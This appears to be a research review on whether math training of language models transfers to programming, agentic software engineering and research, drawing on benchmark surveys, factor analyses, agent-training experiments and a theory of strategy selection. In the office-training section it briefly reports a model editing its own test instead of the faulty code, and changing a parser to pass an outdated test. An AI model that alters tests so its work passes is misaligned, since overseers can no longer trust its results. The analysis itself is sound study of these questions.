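The five models gained an average of 1.9 points in math and 1.7 points elsewhere, so the headline loss of 3.19 points doesn't describe the effect of math training. But the 1.7-point gain isn't good evidence of transfer, because it comes entirely from OREAL-7B, which got no better at math. Improved math therefore can't explain that model's gains elsewhere. Its MBPP score rose from 20.4 to 80.9, and its TabFact score rose from 8.6 to 27.6, which is still far below chance. The training probably fixed some of the ways the model failed to give a usable answer.

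Only DeepScaleR and STILL-3 improved meaningfully at math. They started from the same model and made similar gains, but DeepScaleR also improved on other tasks, while STILL-3 got slightly worse at them. DeepScaleR is the survey's best example of positive transfer. It scored higher than its starting model on all seven programming benchmarks and four of the five knowledge benchmarks, though the gains were modest, such as from 17.5 to 23.0 on LiveCodeBench and from 58.6 to 59.7 on LegalBench. STILL-3 made no gain on LiveCodeBench and lost three points on HumanEval.

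Hu and colleagues also broke the results down by subject and found that math-trained models gained 2.18 points on math and 4.77 on code. The math figure is the average for four of the models, without OREAL-32B, and most of the code gain comes from OREAL-7B's jump on MBPP. Including OREAL-32B would have lowered the code figure, since its HumanEval score fell from 65.2 to 10.4 and its BigCodeBench score from 15.4 to zero. These falls are as suspicious as the jumps, so the safest conclusion is that one of the two models that learned math also got somewhat better at programming.

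On knowledge, the published models agree better with the controlled experiments. Models trained on math, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on the knowledge benchmarks. That average includes some very large gains and losses, but no math-only model except OREAL-7B changed by more than 4.2 points on any knowledge benchmark.

### What the surveys can't separate

Even a developer's account of its training data may leave out the most important step. Hu and colleagues list the reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as instruction following, and compare the model with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nvidia's model scored 56.2 on the AIME math benchmark, compared with 2.9 for Meta's, and averaged 13.2 points higher on all tasks other than instruction following. Training on instruction following alone is very unlikely to have produced these gains. Nvidia probably also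 trained the model on math at another stage, and the comparison counts the effect of that training as transfer.

Mixed training causes the same problem even when developers disclose it. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, the 7B Qwen model distilled from R1 improved from 14.7 to 55.3 on LiveCodeBench. The index counts this gain as transfer from math, but the model was also trained on R1's code reasoning.

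Five of the 18 models in the survey by Hu and colleagues share one starting model, so any error in testing that model affects all five comparisons. Sharing a starting model also removes one source of variation. DeepCoder-1.5B and DeepScaleR both started from 27.9 on the AIME. DeepCoder-1.5B reached 37.5 after training only on code, while DeepScaleR reached 33.1 after math training. If both developers described their data fully, code training can improve contest math at least as much as math training can.

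Whether a model outscores its starting model can depend on the test conditions. DeepCoder-14B's developers announced that it matched OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at coding. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it scored 35.7 on LiveCodeBench, below its starting model's 40.0. Hu and colleagues limited responses to 16,192 tokens, and DeepCoder-14B may have scored lower because training had taught it to reason at greater length than this.

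Model size might affect transfer, but the two surveys found opposite trends. Huan and colleagues compared two SFT recipes at 7B and 32B, and the larger model lost less performance on non-reasoning tasks both times. Hu and colleagues found that the larger versions of DeepCoder and OREAL did worse out-of-domain than the smaller ones. Four pairs of models are too few to settle the question, and all of the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Neither survey includes agents or research tasks.

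### How scores move together

Another approach is to leave out the starting models and check whether models that score well in one area also score well in others. This addresses the predictive question from the first section and, unlike the two surveys, can include the strongest models.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models' ranks on a math benchmark therefore predict their ranks in coding almost as well as their ranks on another math benchmark.

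Part of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so a benchmark with scores from both will correlate with nearly any other benchmark that covers a similar range. Epoch AI gives this as one reason that FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, correlates highly with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Current models do perform differently on the two, so a forecaster choosing between this year's models should expect a weaker relationship than the published correlations suggest.

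Factor analysis summarises many correlations at once by looking for a few hidden quantities that could produce them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Each benchmark has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor. If one factor explains all the agreement between benchmarks, then

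correlation between two benchmarks = loading of the first × loading of the second.

Every loading in this analysis was above 0.76, so any two benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.58, even if raising a model's score on one never raised its score on the other.

The single factor may be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release period and analysed four benchmarks, two in math, one in code and one in general knowledge. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Scores on contest math seemed to separate from those on grade-school math, simple programming and knowledge. The last period contains just four models, so this is weak evidence at best.

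In larger samples, differences between submitters can look like transfer from math to coding. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of which were modified versions of the same few base models. Who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, twice as much as its architecture did. The team attributes this partly to differences in data and training recipes that the leaderboard doesn't record. A submitter with a good recipe may raise math and coding scores together, which would produce the same correlation as math training that improved coding.

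### Where math and software come apart

Epoch AI also measures how far individual models depart from the general pattern. Its Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, using the formula

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

In the general index, each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty, and each model has one capability score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a math index by keeping the slopes and difficulties fixed and recalculating a model's capability from its math scores alone. A math index of 160 means the model does as well in math as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. The method forces every subject to rise at the same overall pace, so it can't show whether AI has improved faster at math than at software.

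By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in math, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, so the record holder in math was not the best at software. The differences are small next to the 20 points separating GPT-5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same scale. Math scores can thus tell a frontier model from one a generation older, but they are a poor guide to which frontier model is better at software. (Most of the benchmarks in these analyses have answers that a program can check, so the correlations say little about research. A later section covers Epoch AI's grading of models on its own research work.)

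Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Math training would help with research only in the deep world, but math scores would predict research ability in either, as long as developers kept working on both math and research.

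The Claude models offer a little evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, in which models were strong at agentic work but poor at vision and math. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and these models did not become exceptional at math. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, scored within a point of their general index in math. Coding skill may have begun to transfer to math, or Anthropic may have started training harder on math, and the scores would look the same either way.

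## Experiments with agents that do software engineering

The results for Claude suggest that agentic software work depends on abilities that math scores don't measure well. A model working in a real repository has to find the right code, change it without breaking anything else, run tests, work out what any errors mean, and decide when the job is done. The two main experiments below use SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 tasks of this kind from 11 repositories.

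An agent can write good code and still fail a task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* describes a task with 20 requirements for a new feature in FastAPI, a web framework. Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from Moonshot AI, built almost the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place. It failed the task because it passed only 121 of the 137 tests for the new feature. Such near-misses were typical of the model's failures on DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks that add features to existing projects. It failed 83 of these tasks, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour.

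### Math-only training

None of the math-only experiments in the earlier sections gave the trained model a repository to work in, which is the main gap in the evidence on math and programming. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that most open research on this kind of training covers a single domain, typically code or math, and reports gains in that domain. Running existing math-only models and their starting checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified would help fill the gap. Mistral's 24B pair would be a good candidate, since much smaller models might solve too few tasks to show a difference.

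The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, comes closest to a direct test. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) lists published SWE-bench Verified scores of 42.0 for V3 and 49.2 for R1. R1's reinforcement learning included little software engineering, so the 7.2-point gain suggests that training on short checkable problems helps somewhat with real software. But that training covered contest programming, logic and general prompts as well as math, and nobody has measured how much each contributed to the gain.

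Both models also worked inside Agentless, a fixed pipeline that divides the job into stages such as finding the faulty file and writing a repair. The model is given the relevant text and answers one stage at a time, which makes each stage much more like a math problem than the whole job is. R1's score therefore doesn't measure how well it would do the whole job by itself. The surrounding software also greatly affects scores in these tests. In the same list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6 to 53.0 across different systems.

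A model can also excel at contests but be mediocre at working in code repositories. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42, and at two of the most prestigious programming contests. The table compares it with a Qwen model of similar size.

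| Benchmark | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| IMO AnswerBench (olympiad math) | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| HMMT February 2025 (contest math) | 94.6 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 21.1 | 40.5 |

NVIDIA's model leads by 12.6 points in contest programming but trails by 19 points in repository work. Its training included plenty of software data, with 125,000 examples of agents at work, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on software tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model needs more agentic reinforcement learning and pretraining that gives it stronger knowledge.

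This comparison is better evidence about whether math scores predict software ability than about what math training causes. The two models had different pretraining, and NVIDIA's model learned most of its math by imitating millions of solutions from stronger models. Still, if agents mostly needed skill at contests, we would not expect the model with the lower math scores to do so much better at software engineering.

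Training on single-step tasks seems to help agents a little. In a preliminary experiment, the NVIDIA team compared fine-tuning a model on agent runs alone with fine-tuning it on a mixture of agent runs and single-step tasks, such as locating a bug or writing a test. On SWE-bench Verified, where one point is only five problems, the mixture raised pass@1 from 48.9 to 49.9 and pass@4 from 62.8 to 65.2.

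### From office work to repositories

There is better evidence that training on office tasks transfers to repository work than that training on math does, even though office tasks seem less related to programming. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, trained a model on office tasks and found that it got better at software engineering. Surge built the training tasks itself and has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks teach general skills.

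*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, and Mehta and colleagues give further results from the same training run. The team trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks in 27 categories, such as reconciling spreadsheets, scheduling and searching the web. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. A program then checked the files the model produced against a list of criteria.

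| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 tasks. To explain it, Ritchie and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks and identified four behaviours that had improved.

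One was choosing the right immediate goal. In an office task about how often clicks on a homepage led to store visits, the original model divided clicks by visits and carried on after noticing that some rates exceeded 100%, whereas the trained model divided visits by clicks. In NodeBB, a forum program, the original model rewrote logic that existing functions provided and changed how the program treated missing objects, while the trained model found and used those functions.

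The trained model was also better at keeping track of what it had learned about its surroundings. When spreadsheet cells contained formulas, the original model discarded them as non-numeric, while the trained model reopened the file to get the calculated values. In Ansible, an automation tool, the original model called a function by a name that the file had not imported. Its own test exposed the error, but it changed the test instead of the faulty code.

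Another behaviour, which the team calls goal stability, is keeping to the original requirement while fixing a smaller problem. The original model correctly rejected a first-year course from a student's schedule, then added it back while repairing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote a parser that met the request, then changed it to pass an old test that expected the previous behaviour. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date.

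The remaining behaviour was verification. While moving functions out of a component of a chat program, the original model checked that the new versions existed but did not check whether other files still called the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls, updated them and ran a type check.

Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks show the same pattern. After training, the share of attempts that ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and testing started earlier. The trained model looked things up about as often but reread less, and its average change added 112 lines, down from 416. Smaller changes aren't always better, but these also overlapped more with the files that human developers had changed.

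### What the office experiment leaves open

Ritchie and colleagues studied only the 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the trained model solved and the original model failed, so their examples are all successes. Since the net gain was about 42, the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 is unlikely to be chance, but reading the 35 losses might have shown that the model also learned bad habits.

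The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The original model rarely completed an office task, so the team first fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. Those attempts contained no software engineering, but the model could have learned Kimi's general habits from them, such as checking results before finishing. Mehta and colleagues say they can't attribute the gains to either stage based on this experiment.

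Part of the improvement may come from the model simply trying harder. For attempts that met fewer than half of the criteria, the reward had a floor:

floor = 0.05 × tool calls (counting at most 6) + 0.05 for ending normally + 0.05 for using more than three different tools.

An attempt could therefore earn 0.40 without meeting any criteria. The team needed some form of partial credit because all-or-nothing rewards would almost always have been zero, but this form directly rewards persistence. It doesn't directly reward running tests or preserving requirements, so it doesn't explain the changes in those behaviors well. The training tasks also included work in a command-line terminal, which agents rely on in repositories, so some of the tools were familiar even though the subject was new.

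### Training on coding tasks

Surge's other experiment, from October 2026, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 700 terminal tasks as well as the 1,000 repository tasks mentioned earlier. It used reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation stage. On repository tasks, an attempt that broke any existing behaviour covered by the tests earned nothing. Otherwise,

reward = tests of the requested behaviour passed ÷ tests of the requested behaviour.

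Partial credit is useful here because complete successes are rare. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time, and with an all-or-nothing reward the model would learn nothing from those groups. Mistral found that partial credit slightly hurt performance on contest programming, where complete solutions are much easier to find.

The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks.

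| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Half of the intervals include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon reflects the model solving five of 20 tasks, up from one. The combined evidence is stronger. Surge estimates an overall gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 only once because they share most of their tasks.

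All six benchmarks consist mainly of programming and other technical computer work, so the transfer is to longer jobs and unfamiliar tools, not to a new subject. Training contained nothing like SWE-Marathon, where the agent builds complete systems that experts estimate could take a person up to 400 hours. On two of the benchmarks, the model also ran inside agent software it had not used in training, and it gained more than 14 points on each.

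Surge again compared attempts at the same tasks, and many of the differences it found were in how the models checked their work. On a numerical task in two dimensions, the original model assumed that one dimension was enough and tested its program against data built on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input should produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. When it had to write a decompressor without any compressed files to test it on, it wrote a compressor first. Despite this checking, the median length of its attempts on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98.

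Surge links these habits to features of its tasks, such as hidden tests that force the model to find its own evidence. That is plausible, but Surge trained only one version of the model. Training a second version with the tests visible, or without the penalty for breaking old behaviour, would show whether these features matter.

### From software back to math

If reasoning skills are general, training on software should also improve math. *SWE-RL* reported that it did. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to reproduce bug fixes from public code repositories. Each prompt contained a problem description, the full text of the files the developer had changed, and some related files that needed no change. The reward was −1 for a wrongly formatted answer and otherwise ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the text of the model's change matched the developer's. The team did not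 run the code during training.

The table compares the original model with this one and with a model fine-tuned on written solutions to similar problems, mixed with general data.

| Benchmark | Original | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, strict scoring | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient scoring | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
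| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Strict scoring accepted a math answer only in the layout the prompt requested, while lenient scoring also accepted an answer in a box. Under lenient scoring, the gain from reinforcement learning shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8, so nearly three quarters of it came from putting answers in the requested format. The SFT model's apparent nine-point loss becomes a gain of 0.8 points. Most of the difference between the two models on math therefore disappears, although Wei and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught general reasoning while SFT made the model worse on average.

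The larger gains on CRUXEval are more convincing evidence of better reasoning about code. However, SFT produced most of the same improvement, so the gains are not specific to reinforcement learning.

Formatting also makes the software engineering result harder to interpret. Given the right files and one try, the original model fixed 5.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and the trained model fixed 34.8%. But only 12.2% of the original model's answers were in the required format, compared with 95.6% of the trained model's. Among correctly formatted answers, the original model succeeded about 44% of the time and the trained model about 36%. This doesn't mean that training made the model worse, because the original model may have managed the format mainly on easier problems. The comparison with the SFT model is fairer because both models followed the format about equally often. The model trained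 with reinforcement learning fixed 5.2 percentage points more of the problems than the SFT model did.

The trained model worked in a pipeline like R1's and never learned to use tools, whereas Xiaomi's experiment used real agents. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on about 120,000 coding tasks in which the model read and edited files, ran commands and earned rewards from tests. Xiaomi reports that this training also improved performance on other agent tasks, math, contest programming and general reasoning, and suggests that agent training develops broadly useful problem-solving skills.

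Another of Xiaomi's results suggests limits to this transfer. The company trained several specialist models from a common starting model and then used the best one on each benchmark as a teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, the best specialist scored 74.2, compared with 67.8 for the starting model. But on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge, the best available teacher was the starting model. Coding practice therefore probably transferred little to these subjects, because a coding specialist that had become much better at them should have been the better teacher.

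### When agent training lowers other scores

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that practice at a long task can make an agent worse, although Surge's results might suggest that any such practice helps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The model could barely do some of these tasks at first, so the team fine-tuned it on example runs from every environment except Sokoban.

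| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Success rates rose sharply in the environment used for training and fell in all twelve comparisons in other environments. Training in SciWorld lowered success rates in the other environments by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 6.7 for ALFWorld, and the paper describes this smaller loss as better generalisation.

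Training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, reduced performance elsewhere less than training on ALFWorld's simulated housework, so realism didn't explain these differences. Liu and colleagues point to how much text describes each situation and how many steps a task takes. Both are fairly high in SciWorld and Sokoban, while WebShop tasks take fewer steps and ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long as those of the other three. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the team tested one part of it by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training. This reduced the average loss in all six cases, but only one score in an untrained environment ended above its starting value.

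When the team trained the model in ALFWorld without letting it write out its reasoning before acting, it learned ALFWorld nearly as well, but its success rate in WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it could reason. A model that acts without reasoning can apparently learn shortcuts that work in one environment but not in others.

### Task structure and subject

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that training on office work helped with software because both involve long chains of dependent steps, requirements that are easy to forget, and results that need checking. On this view, the structure of the training tasks matters more than their subject. The contrast between Nemotron-Cascade 2's contest and repository scores fits this explanation, since both involve programming but only repository work has that structure. The doubling in test runs after office training is also easier to explain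 this way than as new knowledge about software.

The gains on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.8 points from office tasks and 4.7 from coding tasks, do not clearly support the same view. The office-trained model started at 20.5 and had the extra imitation stage, while the coding-trained model started at 60.1, where further gains may be harder. Surge never trained the same model on equal amounts of each kind of task. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that office tasks could have been a much less efficient way to improve software engineering.

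Shared structure can't be enough for transfer, because every environment in the January study required a sequence of actions with feedback, and training in one still hurt performance in the others. The variety of Surge's office tasks may explain the difference. A shortcut that works for one spreadsheet tool is of little use across 27 categories of work, while the same few tricks work throughout the household simulator. Surge saw a similar limit when it repeated its 363 tasks, as a second and third pass brought no improvement and eventually made performance worse. The models also differed greatly in size and initial skill, so variety is only one possible explanation.

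*KLong* (2026), a study of training for extremely long tasks, adds little evidence that task length is important. Its agent's score rose from 60.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of ten problems, and from 14.6% to 16.7% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a gain of about one task out of 48.

If structure does matter most, ordinary math training should help repository work less than it helps contest programming. Math problems can teach a model to reason at length and check calculations, which should help it diagnose a bug once it has the right code. But a math problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and the model never has to search for missing information or avoid breaking something that already works. R1's modest gain in a pipeline is about what we would expect if this is right, but we would also expect it if most of the gain came from training on contest programming.

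To test this, a team could train separate copies of one model on math, single-step bug fixes and office tasks, using the same method and amount of computation, and compare them on SWE-Bench Pro. If office tasks helped more than bug fixes, the structure of the training tasks would matter more than their subject. The team could also vary the structure while keeping the subject fixed, by comparing a model trained only on math tasks that an agent solves in a terminal with one trained on the same math in its usual form. NVIDIA has converted 162,000 math examples into such terminal tasks, but trained on them together with code and software tasks. The comparison would show whether an agent can learn to manage long work from math or needs practice on software.

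## Theories of why training on math transfers or fails to

Until someone runs those comparisons, theory is the best guide to what math training could add to longer, less tidy work. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and some of that behaviour is useful outside math. The main theories share this premise but differ on which behaviour transfers and whether training can produce anything the starting model could not already do.

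### Choosing a strategy

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley treat a response as two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as deriving a formula or searching through all the cases, from a fixed library that serves every task. It then executes the strategy and gives an answer:

P(strategy and answer | problem) = P(strategy | problem) × P(answer | problem, strategy).

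One theory is that math training transfers by changing which strategies a model chooses. If training makes the model choose systematic search more often, it may also choose search more often on other problems that it represents in a similar way. Getting better at carrying out algebra, however, may not help it at all in medicine.

The theory measures this similarity with a number. The model represents each problem by a list of features, which the theory holds fixed during training. The overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem x is

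c(x′, x) = (features of x′ · features of x) ÷ (features of x · features of x).

A problem has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with a problem whose features are unrelated. The transfer theorem gives the chance that the model picks strategy z on the new problem after any amount of training:

new P(z | x′) ∝ old P(z | x′) × product over training problems x of [new P(z | x) ÷ old P(z | x)]^c(x′, x).

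The last step is to rescale the results so they add up to 1. If training triples a strategy's probability on one math problem, it boosts the strategy by up to three times on a similar problem, and by less on a less similar one.

The result is simpler if training runs to its limit. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which it works. Only the strategies with the highest total survive on the new problem, and they keep their original proportions:

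final P(right strategy) = old P(surviving and right) ÷ old P(surviving).

Suppose that math rewards derivation and systematic search equally, and that a model that executes every strategy perfectly faces a new kind of task that resembles math.

| Strategy | Before training | After math training |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 20% | 50% |
| Systematic search | 20% | 50% |
| Guessing | 30% | 0% |
| Gathering evidence | 30% | 0% |

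The same math training raises the model's success rate from 20% to 50% on a task that needs search but lowers it from 30% to zero on a task that needs evidence. The first result is positive transfer and the second is complete forgetting, although the two tasks resemble math to the same degree.

The zero appears only because training never stops. Suppose instead that training raises the combined share of derivation and search on math problems from 40% to 90%, and that the new task's overlap with those problems is 0.5. The log-odds of picking either approach then move half as far on the new task as on the math problems, so the combined share rises from 40% to 71%. The chance of picking the right approach rises from 20% to about 35% if the task needs search, but falls from 30% to about 15% if it needs evidence. With zero overlap, training on math doesn't change these chances.

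Transfer can also depend on small details of the training set. If derivation works on every math problem but search fails on a few, derivation succeeds more often overall and eventually replaces search, even on the new task. Success on the new task, which needs search, then falls from 20% to zero instead of rising to 50%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in which a correct strategy can lose probability because it is less general than the alternatives.

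The theory also explains why SFT tends to cause more forgetting. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that gets the right answer, while SFT reinforces only those in the teacher's solutions. If the teacher always used derivation, the student would stop using search, even though search would have worked.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the features of different training problems are unrelated, or at least linearly independent, and that the model can learn every training answer. It also assumes a slight penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model would end up using only the correct strategies that were most probable to begin with. The step from strategies to scores also assumes that math training leaves execution on the new task unchanged.

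Real training breaks several of these assumptions because it changes the features and uses thousands of contest problems that resemble one another. The theorem therefore helps explain how gains and losses can occur together more than it helps predict their size. Cheng and colleagues say their transfer results are compatible with it, but they did not measure the overlaps and use them to predict the scores in advance.

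They did test a related prediction about how scores rise with computation. Over a limited range, the theory implies that

score ≈ starting score + slope × log(computation ÷ reference amount).

This curve and an S-shaped alternative were fitted to the first 200 steps of two runs, which were then continued to step 350. The curves predicted the later math scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. If that holds more widely, gains from transfer will be harder to forecast than gains in the trained subject.

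For research, the theory predicts that math training should help with proving a lemma or searching a space of designs, but help less with deciding which experiment would settle a question. Many projects need several strategies in turn, so a model that becomes less likely to pick one of them can become less likely to complete the project. With the partly trained model from the illustration, the chance of picking derivation and then search rises from 4% to about 13%, but the chance of picking derivation and then evidence falls from 6% to about 5%, because the gain in derivation doesn't make up for the loss in gathering evidence.

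### Counting strategies

The Berkeley team tested whether strategies shift by giving Qwen3-14B-Base and its math-trained version the same 240 questions in math, science and programming. Each model answered every question 16 times. A language model described the strategy behind each response, then grouped the descriptions without information on which model had produced them or whether the answers were correct.

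The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after math training, with the largest decreases on programming questions. One question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The starting model kept a sorted list and used binary search in eight responses, compared pairs directly in six, and sorted the positions in two. The trained model used binary search in all 16 responses.

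But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On one question, the starting model always compared every pair of matches between two text patterns, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 responses.

Training may not have created those strategies, because a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Some strategies would look new even without training, and a second batch of 16 responses from the starting model would show how many. The comparison supports the idea that math training changes which strategies a model tends to use, including on programming questions, but it doesn't show whether a strategy is new or was just rare in the starting model.

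### The dispute over coverage

The debate about coverage is also about this distinction. Yue and colleagues took their trained models' lower coverage as a sign that training only makes existing abilities more reliable. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported higher coverage after much longer training, especially on puzzles where the starting model did badly, and concluded that training can extend what a model can do.

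The strategy model can produce both results. Suppose that 80 of 100 problems need search and 20 need evidence. With the probabilities from the first illustration, the model solves 22% in one attempt before training, and all of them given enough attempts. After training, it solves 40% in one attempt but never more than 80%, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues found this pattern.

If a model uses the right strategy for a puzzle in one of every 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that rate to one in 200, the chance becomes 99%. Measured coverage then rises sharply, as in *ProRL*, even though the model has gained no new strategy. Coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems with a success rate of around 1 in N, and there can be few of these.

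Cheng and colleagues found changes in both directions when they gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem. BoxNet, in the table, is a puzzle task from Reasoning Gym, an automatically generated collection.

| Model | Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| Qwen | AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen | AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
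| Qwen | CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| Qwen | GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| Qwen | BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma | AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma | BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Some of these changes mean very little. For Qwen, the change on each AIME exam comes from two of the 30 questions. On the 2024 exam, the model no longer solved two questions after math training, but the starting model had solved one of them only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On the 2025 exam, the trained model solved two new questions, one 24 times and the other once.

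Guessing can also raise coverage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. GPQA-Diamond questions have four choices, so a model that varies its answers is almost certain to pick the right one at least once. A model that guesses less may therefore lose coverage without losing any ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that comparisons of coverage can change when graders check the reasoning as well as the answer.

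BoxNet gives better evidence, because both models gained at least 14 points of coverage from training on math alone. The clearest loss was in the Qwen model whose math training also included programming problems. One CodeContests problem is to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. After training on math and code, all 1,024 programs ran out of time. On another problem, about switching lamps on in groups, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74.

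The way the team rewarded code may have contributed to the loss. A program's reward was the fraction of ten tests it passed, so a program too slow for large inputs could still get most of the reward. Mistral suspected that partial credit carried this risk.

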